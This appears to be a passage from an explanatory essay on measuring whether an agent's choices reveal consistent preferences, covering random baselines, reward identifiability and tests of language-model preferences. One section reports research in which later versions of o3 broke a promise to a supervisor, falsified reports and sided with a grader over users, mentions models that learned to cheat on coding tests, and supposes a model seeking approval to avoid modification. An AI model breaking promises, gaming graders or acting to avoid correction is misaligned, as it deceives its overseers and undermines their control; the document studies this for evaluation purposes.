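The same thing happens with plain menus when the observer splits labels. Suppose an agent chooses by coin flip between each pair of home, Rome, mountaineering and Oslo. In summer it compares home with Rome, Rome with mountaineering, and mountaineering with Oslo, and in winter it compares the other three pairs. Each row below is a different starting list, and the last column gives the average score after any further splits.

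| Labels that the starting list divides by season | Number of labels | Coin flippers without a cycle | Average score of a coin flipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 37.5% | 0.79 |
| Home | 5 | 56% | 0.89 |
| Home and Rome | 6 | 75% | 0.95 |
| Home, Rome and mountaineering | 7 | 100% | 1 |

Dividing three labels by season makes every coin flipper look perfectly consistent, even though the season has no effect on a coin. An average score of 0.89 would be well above chance with four labels, exactly at chance with five and below chance with six. Scores under descriptions of different coarseness are therefore comparable only after the observer subtracts the score a random agent would get under each description.

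This correction can also go wrong, as Polisson found with the milk purchases of 5,648 British households. The fine description treated whole, semi-skimmed and skimmed milk as three goods, while the coarse one described each purchase by its amounts of milk and fat. About 90% of households were consistent under the fine description, which had an area of 0.857. Only 52% were consistent under the coarse one, but its area was almost zero. After subtracting the areas, the coarse description scored much higher, at 0.520 compared with 0.043.

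Most of this lead arose because random shoppers usually buy all three kinds of milk in the same month, and it had little to do with fat. A shopper who cares about only two characteristics will almost never need to buy all three, so the random shoppers usually fail the coarse test. When Polisson allowed the random shoppers to buy only the kinds of milk that the real household had bought that month, the coarse description did slightly worse than the fine one, by 0.007.

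### Which random agent?

Uniform random choice is the usual baseline. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, trace it to the economists Gary Becker, who in 1962 studied shoppers choosing at random, and Stephen Bronars, who in 1987 used such shoppers to measure the power of GARP tests. They add that there are many alternatives to rational choice, and none is an obvious benchmark.

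Andreoni and colleagues prefer to build random agents from real choices, by pooling what different people chose from each budget and drawing one choice per budget. In one of their examples, two people choose from the same two budgets without violating GARP. Uniform random choice would violate it about 12% of the time. Agents built this way from the two people's choices violate it 25% of the time if the people chose near where the budgets cross, and never if they chose elsewhere. In the second case, the test could hardly have detected a violation by anyone who behaves like these two people.

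An evaluator could build artificial agents for comparison by drawing each choice from those that other AI models made on the same menu. If nearly all models agree on every menu, the artificial agents will be consistent too, and a high score will show only that a model makes the usual choices.

Another method uses only the agent's own record. In *Are consumers rational?* (2021), Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues keep a shopper's budgets fixed and shuffle the proportions in which the shopper bought the goods. If the shopper ignored prices, the real record should look no more consistent than the shuffled ones. In an artificial example with nine purchases, the efficiency index was 0.984. Of the 362,880 possible orders, 2.49% gave an index at least that high, so the test rejects random choice at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

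A high score can be weaker evidence against chance than a lower score on a stricter test. Cherchye and colleagues applied the method to the supermarket purchases that Echenique, Lee and Shum had studied. The average efficiency index was 0.95, but at the 1% level they could reject random choice for only 10% of the 494 households. They then tested a stricter model, in which an extra dollar is always worth the same to a household. The median index fell from 0.97 to 0.84, but they could now reject random choice for 24% of households.

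In laboratory experiments with 50 choices per person, researchers rejected random choice at the 1% level for 72% of people who divided money between two recipients and 83% of those who divided it among three. Experimenters can choose budgets that cross often, which gives random choices more chances to be inconsistent. Supermarkets set prices for other reasons, so the budgets in shopping data may cross less often.

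An observer can use their method with other scores, including the splitting count. For menus, the observer could record the position of each choice in its list and shuffle those positions across menus of the same length. Suppose every menu is in alphabetical order and an agent always takes the first option. Its choices never form a cycle, so it scores 1. Every recorded position is "first", so shuffling changes nothing and the shuffled records also score 1. The test therefore gives no evidence that the agent cares about the options.

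Shuffling can also hide a real preference. A shopper who insists on two parts cereal to one part milk buys the same proportions at any price. Cherchye and colleagues have to exclude such shoppers because the test can't distinguish them from shoppers who choose at random.

### Searching makes chance look better

So far the description has been fixed, but an observer who searches for the best one is more likely to find a good score by chance. If each of the 115,975 partitions of ten outcomes gave a random agent a 1-in-1,000 chance of a good score, the agent would get a good score under about 116 of them on average. The observer would report the highest-scoring partition and might not notice the others.

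A small example shows how this happens. An agent flips a coin between home and Rome on five evenings and chooses each at least once, so its choices form a cycle. The observer has recorded 15 yes-or-no features of each evening, such as whether it rained, and none of them has anything to do with the coin. A given feature matches the choices perfectly, or is their exact opposite, with probability 2/32. If the features are independent and each is equally likely to be present or absent, the chance that at least one of them matches is

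1 − (15/16)^15 ≈ 62%.

The observer can then split "home" by that feature and report a consistent agent that likes to stay home in the rain. But the coin has only a 1 in 32 chance of fitting this description on all of five new evenings.

Fixing the list of features in advance limits this problem without removing it, since all 15 features here were on the list beforehand. The observer needs to make two further checks. Random agents should get the benefit of the same search, and the resulting description should work on held-out data, meaning choices that played no part in the search. A full procedure looks like this:

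1. Fix the menus, the allowed features and the search method before looking at any choices.
2. Divide the menus at random into two halves, keeping all repetitions of a menu in the same half.
3. Search the first half for the description that needs the fewest splits, and calculate the score.
4. Simulate at least 1,000 random agents on the same menus, and run the same search on each of them.
5. Subtract the random agents' average score from the real agent's, and report the share of random agents that scored at least as high.
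6. Use the description and ranking from the first half to predict the choices in the second.

The fifth step adapts predictive success from a yes-or-no test to a score by subtracting the average score of random agents from the agent's own. For Maurice, this gives 0.5 − 0.88 = −0.38, and every random agent would have scored at least as high as he did. Even a perfect score on his three menus would exceed the average by only 0.12, and 75% of random agents would also score perfectly. No agent could pass this check on three menus, so the evaluator would have to offer more menus.

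The fourth step can take a lot of computing, because random agents are often very inconsistent, and the splitting count is hardest to find for the graphs such agents produce. A quick heuristic, even if used for every agent, could overcount splits by more for random agents than for a nearly consistent one, which would exaggerate the difference between them. With about 20 labels, the observer can avoid this by computing every score exactly.

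The sixth step requires predictions because consistency within the second half may be too easy to achieve. Four options have six pairs, so each half contains three. Unless those three pairs form a triangle, the choices in that half cannot form a cycle. Predictions are harder to get right by luck. With ten options, the observer could fit a ranking to 23 pairs and predict the other 22. If the agent chose by flipping a coin, the ranking would predict about 11 of those choices correctly on average, and 16 or more only about 3% of the time.

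The description can make these predictions only if it uses features such as rain instead of listing particular evenings. Repetitions of the same menu also need to stay in the same half, because otherwise an agent that merely repeats its earlier answers will be easy to predict.

The second half works as a check only once. If the description fails and the observer looks for a better one, the second half has influenced the search, so the observer has to collect new choices to test the next description.

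## Whether behavior picks out a single description

A description can beat chance and predict new choices even if other descriptions would too. An agent's choices may also determine its score but not which description gives that score. Even if they do determine the description, the agent's goal may remain uncertain.

An observer must split one option in two to make Maurice's choices consistent, and the same is true for the diner who made six choices among five lunches. Any one of Maurice's options can be split, so three descriptions fit his choices equally well, and each allows only one ranking. For the diner, the only description that works separates curry when it was taken from curry when it was left. This description allows six rankings, because the diner never compared the burger or the pizza with the noodles or the tacos. Among those four lunches, the choices show only that the diner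 prefers the burger to the pizza and the noodles to the tacos.

| | Splits needed | Descriptions with that many splits | Rankings each one allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maurice | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Diner | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The splitting count and the merging count each have only one possible value once the observer has fixed the choices, the labels and the allowed splits.

### One finest merger, many coarsest descriptions

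The common refinement of two descriptions puts two outcomes in the same block only if both descriptions do. For example, if one description groups trips by final city and another groups them by price, their common refinement groups them by both.

If two descriptions are consistent, so is their common refinement. Suppose the refinement had a cycle between its blocks. If any arrow in that cycle connected two different blocks of the first description, the first description would have a cycle too. The whole cycle must therefore lie inside one block of the first description and, for the same reason, inside one block of the second. But then it lies inside one block of the common refinement, which contradicts the assumption that it runs between blocks. The common refinement of all consistent descriptions is therefore the finest consistent description.

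Going in the other direction fails. Suppose someone chooses soup over salad at lunch and a film over a concert in the evening. An observer can merge salad with the film, which gives

soup → {salad, film} → concert.

The observer can instead merge soup with the concert, which gives

film → {soup, concert} → salad.

Merging soup with the concert gives a consistent description, and so does merging salad with the film. Making both mergers gives an inconsistent one, because soup over salad gives an arrow from {soup, concert} to {salad, film}, and the film over the concert gives an arrow back. By contrast, combining bisimulations this way always gives another bisimulation, which is why there is a single coarsest bisimulation.

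The single block is still coarser than every other description, so the observer has to require choice-preserving descriptions before asking which is coarsest. For these two choices, three choice-preserving descriptions are consistent and can't be made any coarser. Two are the three-block descriptions above, and the other has two blocks, {soup, film} and {salad, concert}. An observer who starts by merging salad with the film will stop at three blocks and miss the description with two.

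The number of tied descriptions can grow quickly. If an agent has ten separate cycles like Maurice's, among thirty options, then k = 10 and the score is 1 − 10/29, or about 0.66. The observer can divide any one of the three options in each cycle, so 3¹⁰ = 59,049 descriptions give this score.

An observer who can't list all the tied descriptions can still find out which splits they share by forbidding a split and computing k again. Forbidding a split of the curry raises the diner's k from 1 to 2, because each of the two cycles then needs its own split, so every best description must divide the curry. Forbidding a split of "home" leaves Maurice's k at 1, so an observer has no grounds for reporting that Maurice distinguishes two ways of staying home.

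### Trading goals against mistakes

Even a unique description with a unique ranking shows what the agent wants only if the agent chooses what it wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without assuming this. Their observer has all the possible behavioral evidence, knowing the environment completely and what the agent does in every state. The observer must explain the behavior with a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases.

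For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is very short: let the planner produce the observed policy whatever the reward function is. For the commuter who always heads for San Jose, all of these explanations fit:

- The commuter wants to be in San Jose and plans well.
- The commuter wants to avoid San Jose and plans as badly as possible.
- The commuter wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
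- The commuter enjoys each step toward San Jose and never looks further ahead than the next one.

The last explanation uses Shah's construction.

Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior isn't enough to identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any explanation that fits the behavior contains enough information to compute the agent's policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into the explanation that the agent wants nothing and just follows the policy, so this empty explanation is about as short as the shortest possible one. A few more lines can also reverse both the goal and the planner, which leaves the policy unchanged, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. These results assume a programming language in which such operations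 are short.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the empty ones because it has to include many details about human biases. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't solve the problem, because the planner can be just as strange there. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever someone does to help the agent, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

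Reversing an agent's goal doesn't change the index. If an agent always picks what it likes least, the observer draws the same arrows but reads the ranking in reverse, so the splitting count and the description stay the same. An agent with no goal is a more serious problem, because it can also score 1.

Contradictory choices raise the same difficulty. Maurice may distinguish two ways of staying home, or he may have a fixed ranking and have made one mistake. The splitting count treats every contradiction as a missing distinction, while the Houtman–Maks index treats it as a choice to discard. We can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about one another's goals must share assumptions they didn't learn from behavior alone, such as what counts as roughly rational.

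### What remains open when the agent plans well

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what an observer who knows how an agent plans still can't learn about its goal. They assume a finite MDP with known transition probabilities, unlimited data, and an agent that does plan as the observer assumes. They put two reward functions in the same block if both would produce the same data. These blocks partition the possible goals, and the observer can learn only which block contains the agent's goal.

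Take an agent that is optimal and sometimes takes each of its optimal actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function R fits its behavior exactly when there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

where the two sides are equal for the actions the agent takes and only for those. Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and Ψ(s) acts as the value of state s. The observer can choose almost any Ψ and then find rewards to match. Setting Ψ to 0 everywhere, for example, gives a reward of 0 for whatever the agent does and a negative reward for anything else, which is Shah's construction again.

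A wide range of rewards can explain the same behavior even if rewards depend only on where the agent is. For example, one agent walks to position 3 of the circular corridor and stays there. If γ = 0.9 and each time step is worth 0 in position 1 and 1 in position 3, this behavior is optimal when a time step in position 2 is worth anything between −9 and 1. Position 2 could therefore be almost as good as position 3, at 0.9, or much worse than position 1, at −8, with the agent passing through it once to reach position 3. The revealed-preference graph of final positions also leaves positions 1 and 2 unranked, because it has no arrow between them.

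An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its rewards than a perfect one. Many models assume that an agent takes better actions more often, according to a fixed formula, so larger mistakes are rarer. The relative frequency of two actions then shows how much better one is than the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that only two kinds of change to the rewards cannot be detected from such behavior. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. The agent gains extra reward on reaching a state and loses it on leaving. The other moves reward among the possible next states without changing the average. Both results require the mistakes to follow the assumed formula exactly, which human mistakes rarely do.

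Moving reward among next states without changing the average doesn't affect behavior until the transition probabilities change. Suppose a taxi has a 10% chance of breaking down. One passenger gets a reward of 10 for arriving and 0 for a breakdown, and another gets 9 either way. Both average 9, so they make the same choices. If half of all taxis broke down, the first passenger's average would fall to 5 and the second's would stay at 9. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's transition probabilities differ between two environments, a reward function that fits perfectly in the first can give that action any average reward in the second. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state.

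### Predicting choices in a new environment

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its choices in a new environment, because those choices also depend on what it expects its actions to do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can predict. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility according to some model of the world, that the observer can measure this utility, and that the agent correctly predicts the effect of every decision in its training environment.

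In their main example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure, and among them A always works and B works half the time. Suppose all patients then take a drug that sets their blood pressure to this level. The drug changes nothing for the original 40%. For the other 60%, the training data don't show how well either treatment would work at the new level. The system might therefore expect A to work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and B for anywhere from 20% to 80%. A could look up to 80 percentage points better than B or up to 40 points worse, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. With these success rates, the observer could rule out B only if more than two-thirds of the training patients already had that blood pressure.

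Bellot and colleagues also prove that data from several experiments give tighter limits, provided the system predicts correctly in those settings. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, the observer can't rule out any decision. The same is true if the system has learned to pursue a substitute for the measured utility and the observer doesn't know how the two are related. If the observer can assume that the substitute is usually high when the measured utility is high, the data again give some limits.

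A description that scores 1 on one set of menus may not predict the system's choices on other menus. An evaluator can know that a system ranks "the patient recovers" above "the patient stays ill" and still not know which treatment it will choose.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can determine whether a system is an agent without first adopting a reference frame, which is a set of decisions about what to count. They start from a standard account that requires an agent to have four properties, and argue that each involves a choice:

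- An agent has a boundary. But when a person uses a stick to feel the way, the stick could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. In a causal model, whether a system passes this test can depend on which variables the modeler included.
- An agent has a goal. But even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal of setting the room to 20°, so the observer needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
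- An agent adapts. A fixed rule that maps inputs to actions adapts if any change of action counts, but not if only a change of rule counts.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They have not yet defined reference frames mathematically or proved the claim.

The argument that a frame is needed is convincing, but a quantity that depends on a frame can still be measured. A passenger walking forward through a train might move at 3 miles an hour relative to the train and 63 relative to the ground, and you can measure both. Similarly, two observers who agree on the menus, the labels and the allowed splits will compute the same splitting count. MacDermott also defines a score relative to a stated set of variables that the agent may be trying to affect. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest choosing frames by how well they predict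 or explain behavior, which an observer can test on new choices.

The comparison with speed is limited because no formula converts a splitting count from one list of labels to another. An observer who wants the score under a different list has to compute it again, whereas a simple formula converts a speed from one frame to another.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. Adding one more condition to a goal always gives a slightly different goal, and the mouse's path may fit both.

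The observer can answer some of these questions by offering more menus. Suppose the mouse takes cheddar and brie equally often when offered both, but always takes either cheese over bread. The observer can then merge the two cheeses and keep bread separate. The objection still partly holds, because someone can always think of another distinction that no menu has tested, such as whether the mouse would want the cheese tomorrow.

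In another of their examples, the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Wandering at random then looks the same as heading for the hole. If an observer labels outcomes by where the mouse ends up, all the mouse's options lead to the same outcome, so the graph has no arrows. The splitting count would be 0, but as with the twitching robot, no evidence would support it.

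The example with two mice is harder to handle. If both can reach the same cheese, one may move away because it doesn't want the cheese, because it expects the other to get there first, or because it is bluffing. The observer can't tell whether to draw an arrow to the cheese without knowing what the mouse that moved away expected the other to do.

Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside the system avoids these problems. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. The test is demanding because many different sets of weights can produce the same behavior, and the result doesn't rule out finding traces of a goal in a network's activity.

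They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits the model someone uses to study it. They accept that such scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the methods in suitable settings. If "objective" means independent of every frame, they are right, and the index isn't objective. But an evaluator comparing two AI systems needs only a frame that applies equally to both and that others can check.

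### Menus and experiments that separate the candidates

An observer with several tied descriptions can look for a choice about which they disagree. For Maurice, one more menu is enough. Suppose that each candidate description says that one option becomes unattractive when a certain other option is available. The three descriptions then predict different choices when Maurice can stay home, go to Rome or go mountaineering:

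| What Maurice might dislike | What he would choose from all three |
|---|---|
| Staying home when he could go mountaineering | Rome |
| Going to Rome when he could stay home | Mountaineering |
| Going mountaineering when he could go to Rome | Home |

The observer has to put each description into words before offering the new menu. If home were instead especially attractive when Maurice could go to Rome, the same split of "home" would predict that he stays home.

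Changing the environment can also help, because two outcomes that always occurred together may then occur separately. MacDermott suggests that a real goal should keep predicting behavior after such a change, while a spurious one that was only correlated with it should not. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that its designers rewarded it for. "Has the coin" and "is at the right-hand end" describe the same outcome while the coin is at the right-hand end of the level, but different outcomes once the coin is somewhere else.

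If an agent plans perfectly, observing its behavior under every possible set of transition probabilities would determine its reward function except for the choice of zero and unit, according to earlier work that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss. If the agent may plan badly, Armstrong and Mindermann's own result still applies, no matter how many environments the observer tries.

When a company trains a language model by reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. An observer could sort those outputs by whether the grader rewards them or by whether the users or developers want them. A well-designed grader usually rewards what the developers want, so both descriptions sort the outputs the same way and fit the model's behavior equally well. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two descriptions by changing a model's beliefs.

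One experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a single training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Copies of each version were trained on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents might state that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, while a second copy's documents would state the reverse. The difference between the two copies' behavior shows whose preference has more influence. The documents described only what people and graders prefer, never how AI models behave, so the model couldn't just imitate behavior it had read about.

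This design avoids two problems. A model that reads about the grader's preference in its instructions may recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior. A model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users share it, so following the grader could be a way of serving users. Giving the grader and the users opposite preferences rules out that explanation.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four tests.

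On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less over training when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything they read.

The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

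| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

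The index has to be computed from cases where the grader and leadership conflict together with ordinary cases, where they agree. The cases of conflict alone fit "do what the grader rewards" and "avoid what leadership wants" equally well, because the options the grader rewards are the ones leadership doesn't want. Suppose the late version of the model chooses what the grader rewards and leadership wants in ordinary cases. If the observer sorts outcomes by what leadership wants, the model chooses wanted outcomes over unwanted ones in ordinary cases and the reverse in cases of conflict, which is a cycle. Sorting outcomes by what the grader rewards leaves no cycle, except for the minority of choices where the model picks the option the grader doesn't reward.

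The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. It also relies on the invented documents having changed little besides the model's beliefs. Højmark and colleagues offer some support for this from two models that learned to cheat on coding tests when trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In one test of coding style, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary version of one model and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For the other model, the shifts were 2 and 15 points.

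Even if the grader's rewards are the right description, they may not be what the model ultimately wants. One model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, while another seeks approval so that its developers won't modify it. Both would make the same choices in these experiments. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need a situation in which a grader still gives scores but the model believes they can't affect what happens to it.

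## How stable the score is for language models

Even a well-chosen description is useful only if the score comes out about the same when an evaluator repeats the test. Language models make this hard because their answers can change when the same question is repeated or reworded, or when its options are reordered. Nobody seems to have computed the splitting count for a language model, but researchers have run many other consistency tests, and some arithmetic shows how much random errors could distort the score.

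### What one changed answer can do

Changing one choice moves the splitting count k by at most one. Suppose an agent chose x from some menu and now chooses y instead. Every new arrow starts from y, so the observer can keep the old splits and split y as well, which breaks any new cycle. Reversing the change shows that k can't fall by more than one either. With 20 options, one changed choice moves the score by at most 1/19, or about 0.05. But one changed choice can move the merging count from 0 to its maximum.

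The description is much less stable than the score. The diner who made six choices among five lunches needed one split, and only splitting the curry worked. Suppose the diner also takes noodles over pizza and a burger over noodles. Every cycle still passes through the curry, so nothing changes. Now reverse a single answer, so that the diner takes pizza over a burger. This creates the cycle

noodles → pizza → burger → noodles,

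which doesn't include the curry. One split is still enough and the score is still 0.75, but the observer now has to split the noodles, and no other lunch will do. Someone who had been trying to explain why the diner sometimes refuses curry would have to start again because of one answer.

### Asking more than once

Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of 20 options but gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Comparing every pair takes 190 questions, so the model makes 9.5 errors on average, and the chance that it makes none is about 1 in 17,000. Each error can add one split, so in the worst case the score falls to about 0.5. The score usually falls less than this, because an error between two neighbors in the ranking creates no cycle by itself and one split can break several cycles. But the observer may still report that the model treats an option differently in different contexts when the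 model only made mistakes.

If the observer asks each question five times and takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong result for a pair is

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

That is about 0.2 errors over 190 pairs, and four times out of five there will be none. The method requires 950 questions instead of 190. Real context-dependence still shows up, because the model changes its answer whenever the context returns.

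Repetition works only if the errors are independent. A model's temperature setting controls how random its output is. At a temperature of 0, a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so five repeats may just reproduce the same error. Repeats also help little when two options are almost tied. If the model picks the worse option 45% of the time, a majority of five is still wrong 41% of the time.

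An evaluator can also skip the sampling and read the probability of each answer from the model's output, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) does. This is less useful for models that reason before answering. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that once such a model has finished reasoning, the probability of its next action approaches 1, even if the model was uncertain beforehand. So the evaluator has to run the whole chain of reasoning several times and count the answers.

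### From shopping budgets to states of the world

Economists began by giving language models the same budget problems they give people. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Chen, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in tasks about risk, time, other people's welfare and food. The average efficiency index, which is 1 for choices that satisfy GARP, was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than for people in similar experiments. But each task had only two goods and fairly few budgets, so the test was less demanding than it could have been. In 2025 another researcher found that giving a model a role such as "biotechnology expert" made it violate GARP considerably more often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the results of such tests as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

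Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, moved from budgets to states of the world. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. For most experiments they asked each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, and they presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

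P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When two outcomes have equal means the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as the means move apart. Larger models fitted this formula better.

Mazeika and colleagues also sampled groups of three outcomes and checked for cycles. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the groups contained one, compared with 25% for random choices. But a low rate of three-way cycles doesn't guarantee a high score on the index. If a model ranks 20 options and makes one error, choosing the last option over the first, it creates 18 cycles among the 1,140 possible groups of three, or 1.6%, and one split removes them all. If it instead makes six errors in separate parts of the ranking, each between two options with exactly one other option between them, it creates only six cycles, or 0.5%, but removing them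 takes six splits.

| Errors in a ranking of 20 options | Groups of three with a cycle | Splits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, between first and last | 1.6% | 1 | 0.95 |
| Six, each across one neighbor | 0.5% | 6 | 0.68 |

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether surface details mattered by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rewording the question, renaming the options and placing the question inside long software logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted utilities were strongly correlated across these variations. This correlation is across all outcomes, so it can stay high even if the model's choices change for many pairs that are close in value.

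For pairs like these, the answer often depended on the order of the options. GPT-4o tended to pick the option labeled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the option labeled B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when forced to choose. In support, they found that averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 tie, made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

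They also tried open-ended questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. That is far better than guessing from a long list, but the ranking still failed to predict more than a third of the answers. In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, rankings built from 43,960 chat questions similarly predicted behavior on new prompts in some cases but not in others.

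### Making an option better

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this principle to challenge Utility Engineering. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each outcome they took from the earlier study, making a ladder with seven rungs. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. People reviewed the versions, and GPT-5.5 checked that the order was clear. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

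Ajayi and colleagues then asked models to choose between each rung and each of 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, at a temperature of 0. A model's win rate is how often it picks the rung over the statement, which should never fall as the rungs improve. In one example from the slides for the study, MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, the rungs described a person's happiness and the statement was about saving an alligator's life. GLM-4.5 Hybrid's win rate fell at two points where the happiness increased.

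When choosing between two rungs of the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But only 59.5% of the win-rate curves never fell going up the ladder, and the average share ranged from 10.1% to 80.1% across models. The table gives this share for the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with reasoning both off and on.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
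| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models much more consistent, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid less so. Consistency didn't steadily rise or fall with model size. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than both the smaller and larger versions, with or without reasoning.

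The figure of 59.5% makes the models look worse than the index probably would. A curve has six steps and fails if it dips even slightly at any of them. If dips were independent and equally likely at each step, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a dip at only about 8% of steps. Many dips also create no cycle. If rung 4 beats the statement 90% of the time and rung 5 beats it 80% of the time, the majority answer is the same for both. A cycle occurs only if the win rate drops below 50%, so that the model prefers rung 4 to the statement, the statement to rung 5, and rung 5 to rung 4. Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, so a large dip probably does take the win rate below 50%.

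They acknowledge that the test is strict and add a more lenient one. For each ladder, they fitted a simple formula to 80% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. The rung's position improved the predictions on about 95% of ladders. The models were therefore responding to how good each option was, but not reliably enough to keep seven versions in order. For the index, this is a reason to start with a few clearly different outcomes. It would be unwise to conclude much about particular subjects, though, because models did worst on personal freedom and religion, which had only three ladders and one ladder respectively.

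### Order, wording and mood

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms separately:

- For completeness, they asked each question twice with the options swapped. The model passed if it chose the same option both times.
- For transitivity, they asked about every pair in a group of three options and looked for cycles.
- For continuity, they offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. The model should switch to the gamble once and never switch back.
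- For independence, they mixed two gambles with the same third gamble and checked whether the model's preference stayed the same.

Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than those that didn't, across several model families. But the prompts in the continuity and independence tests told the model to maximize its monetary gain. A model can pass those two tests by calculating expected values, so they measure arithmetic and instruction-following more than any preference of its own. The transitivity tests suit the index better, since they usually didn't specify a goal.

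Tak and colleagues count a model that always picks the first option as violating completeness, whereas Mazeika and colleagues count it as indifferent. An evaluator computing the splitting count has to choose between these treatments in advance. If every answer adds an arrow, asking such a model in both orders creates a cycle. If the evaluator averages the answers first, the pair is a tie and adds no arrow. An effect of option order can also be mistaken for a preference. One version of Olmo3-7B seemed neutral between known and unknown odds, but it was mostly following the order of the options.

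Giving a model a role can change the ranking behind its score while leaving the score nearly the same. In the same study, Tak and colleagues instructed the model Qwen3-4B to act as though it felt some emotion. Its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, but its choices changed greatly. When it was acting afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was much better on average.

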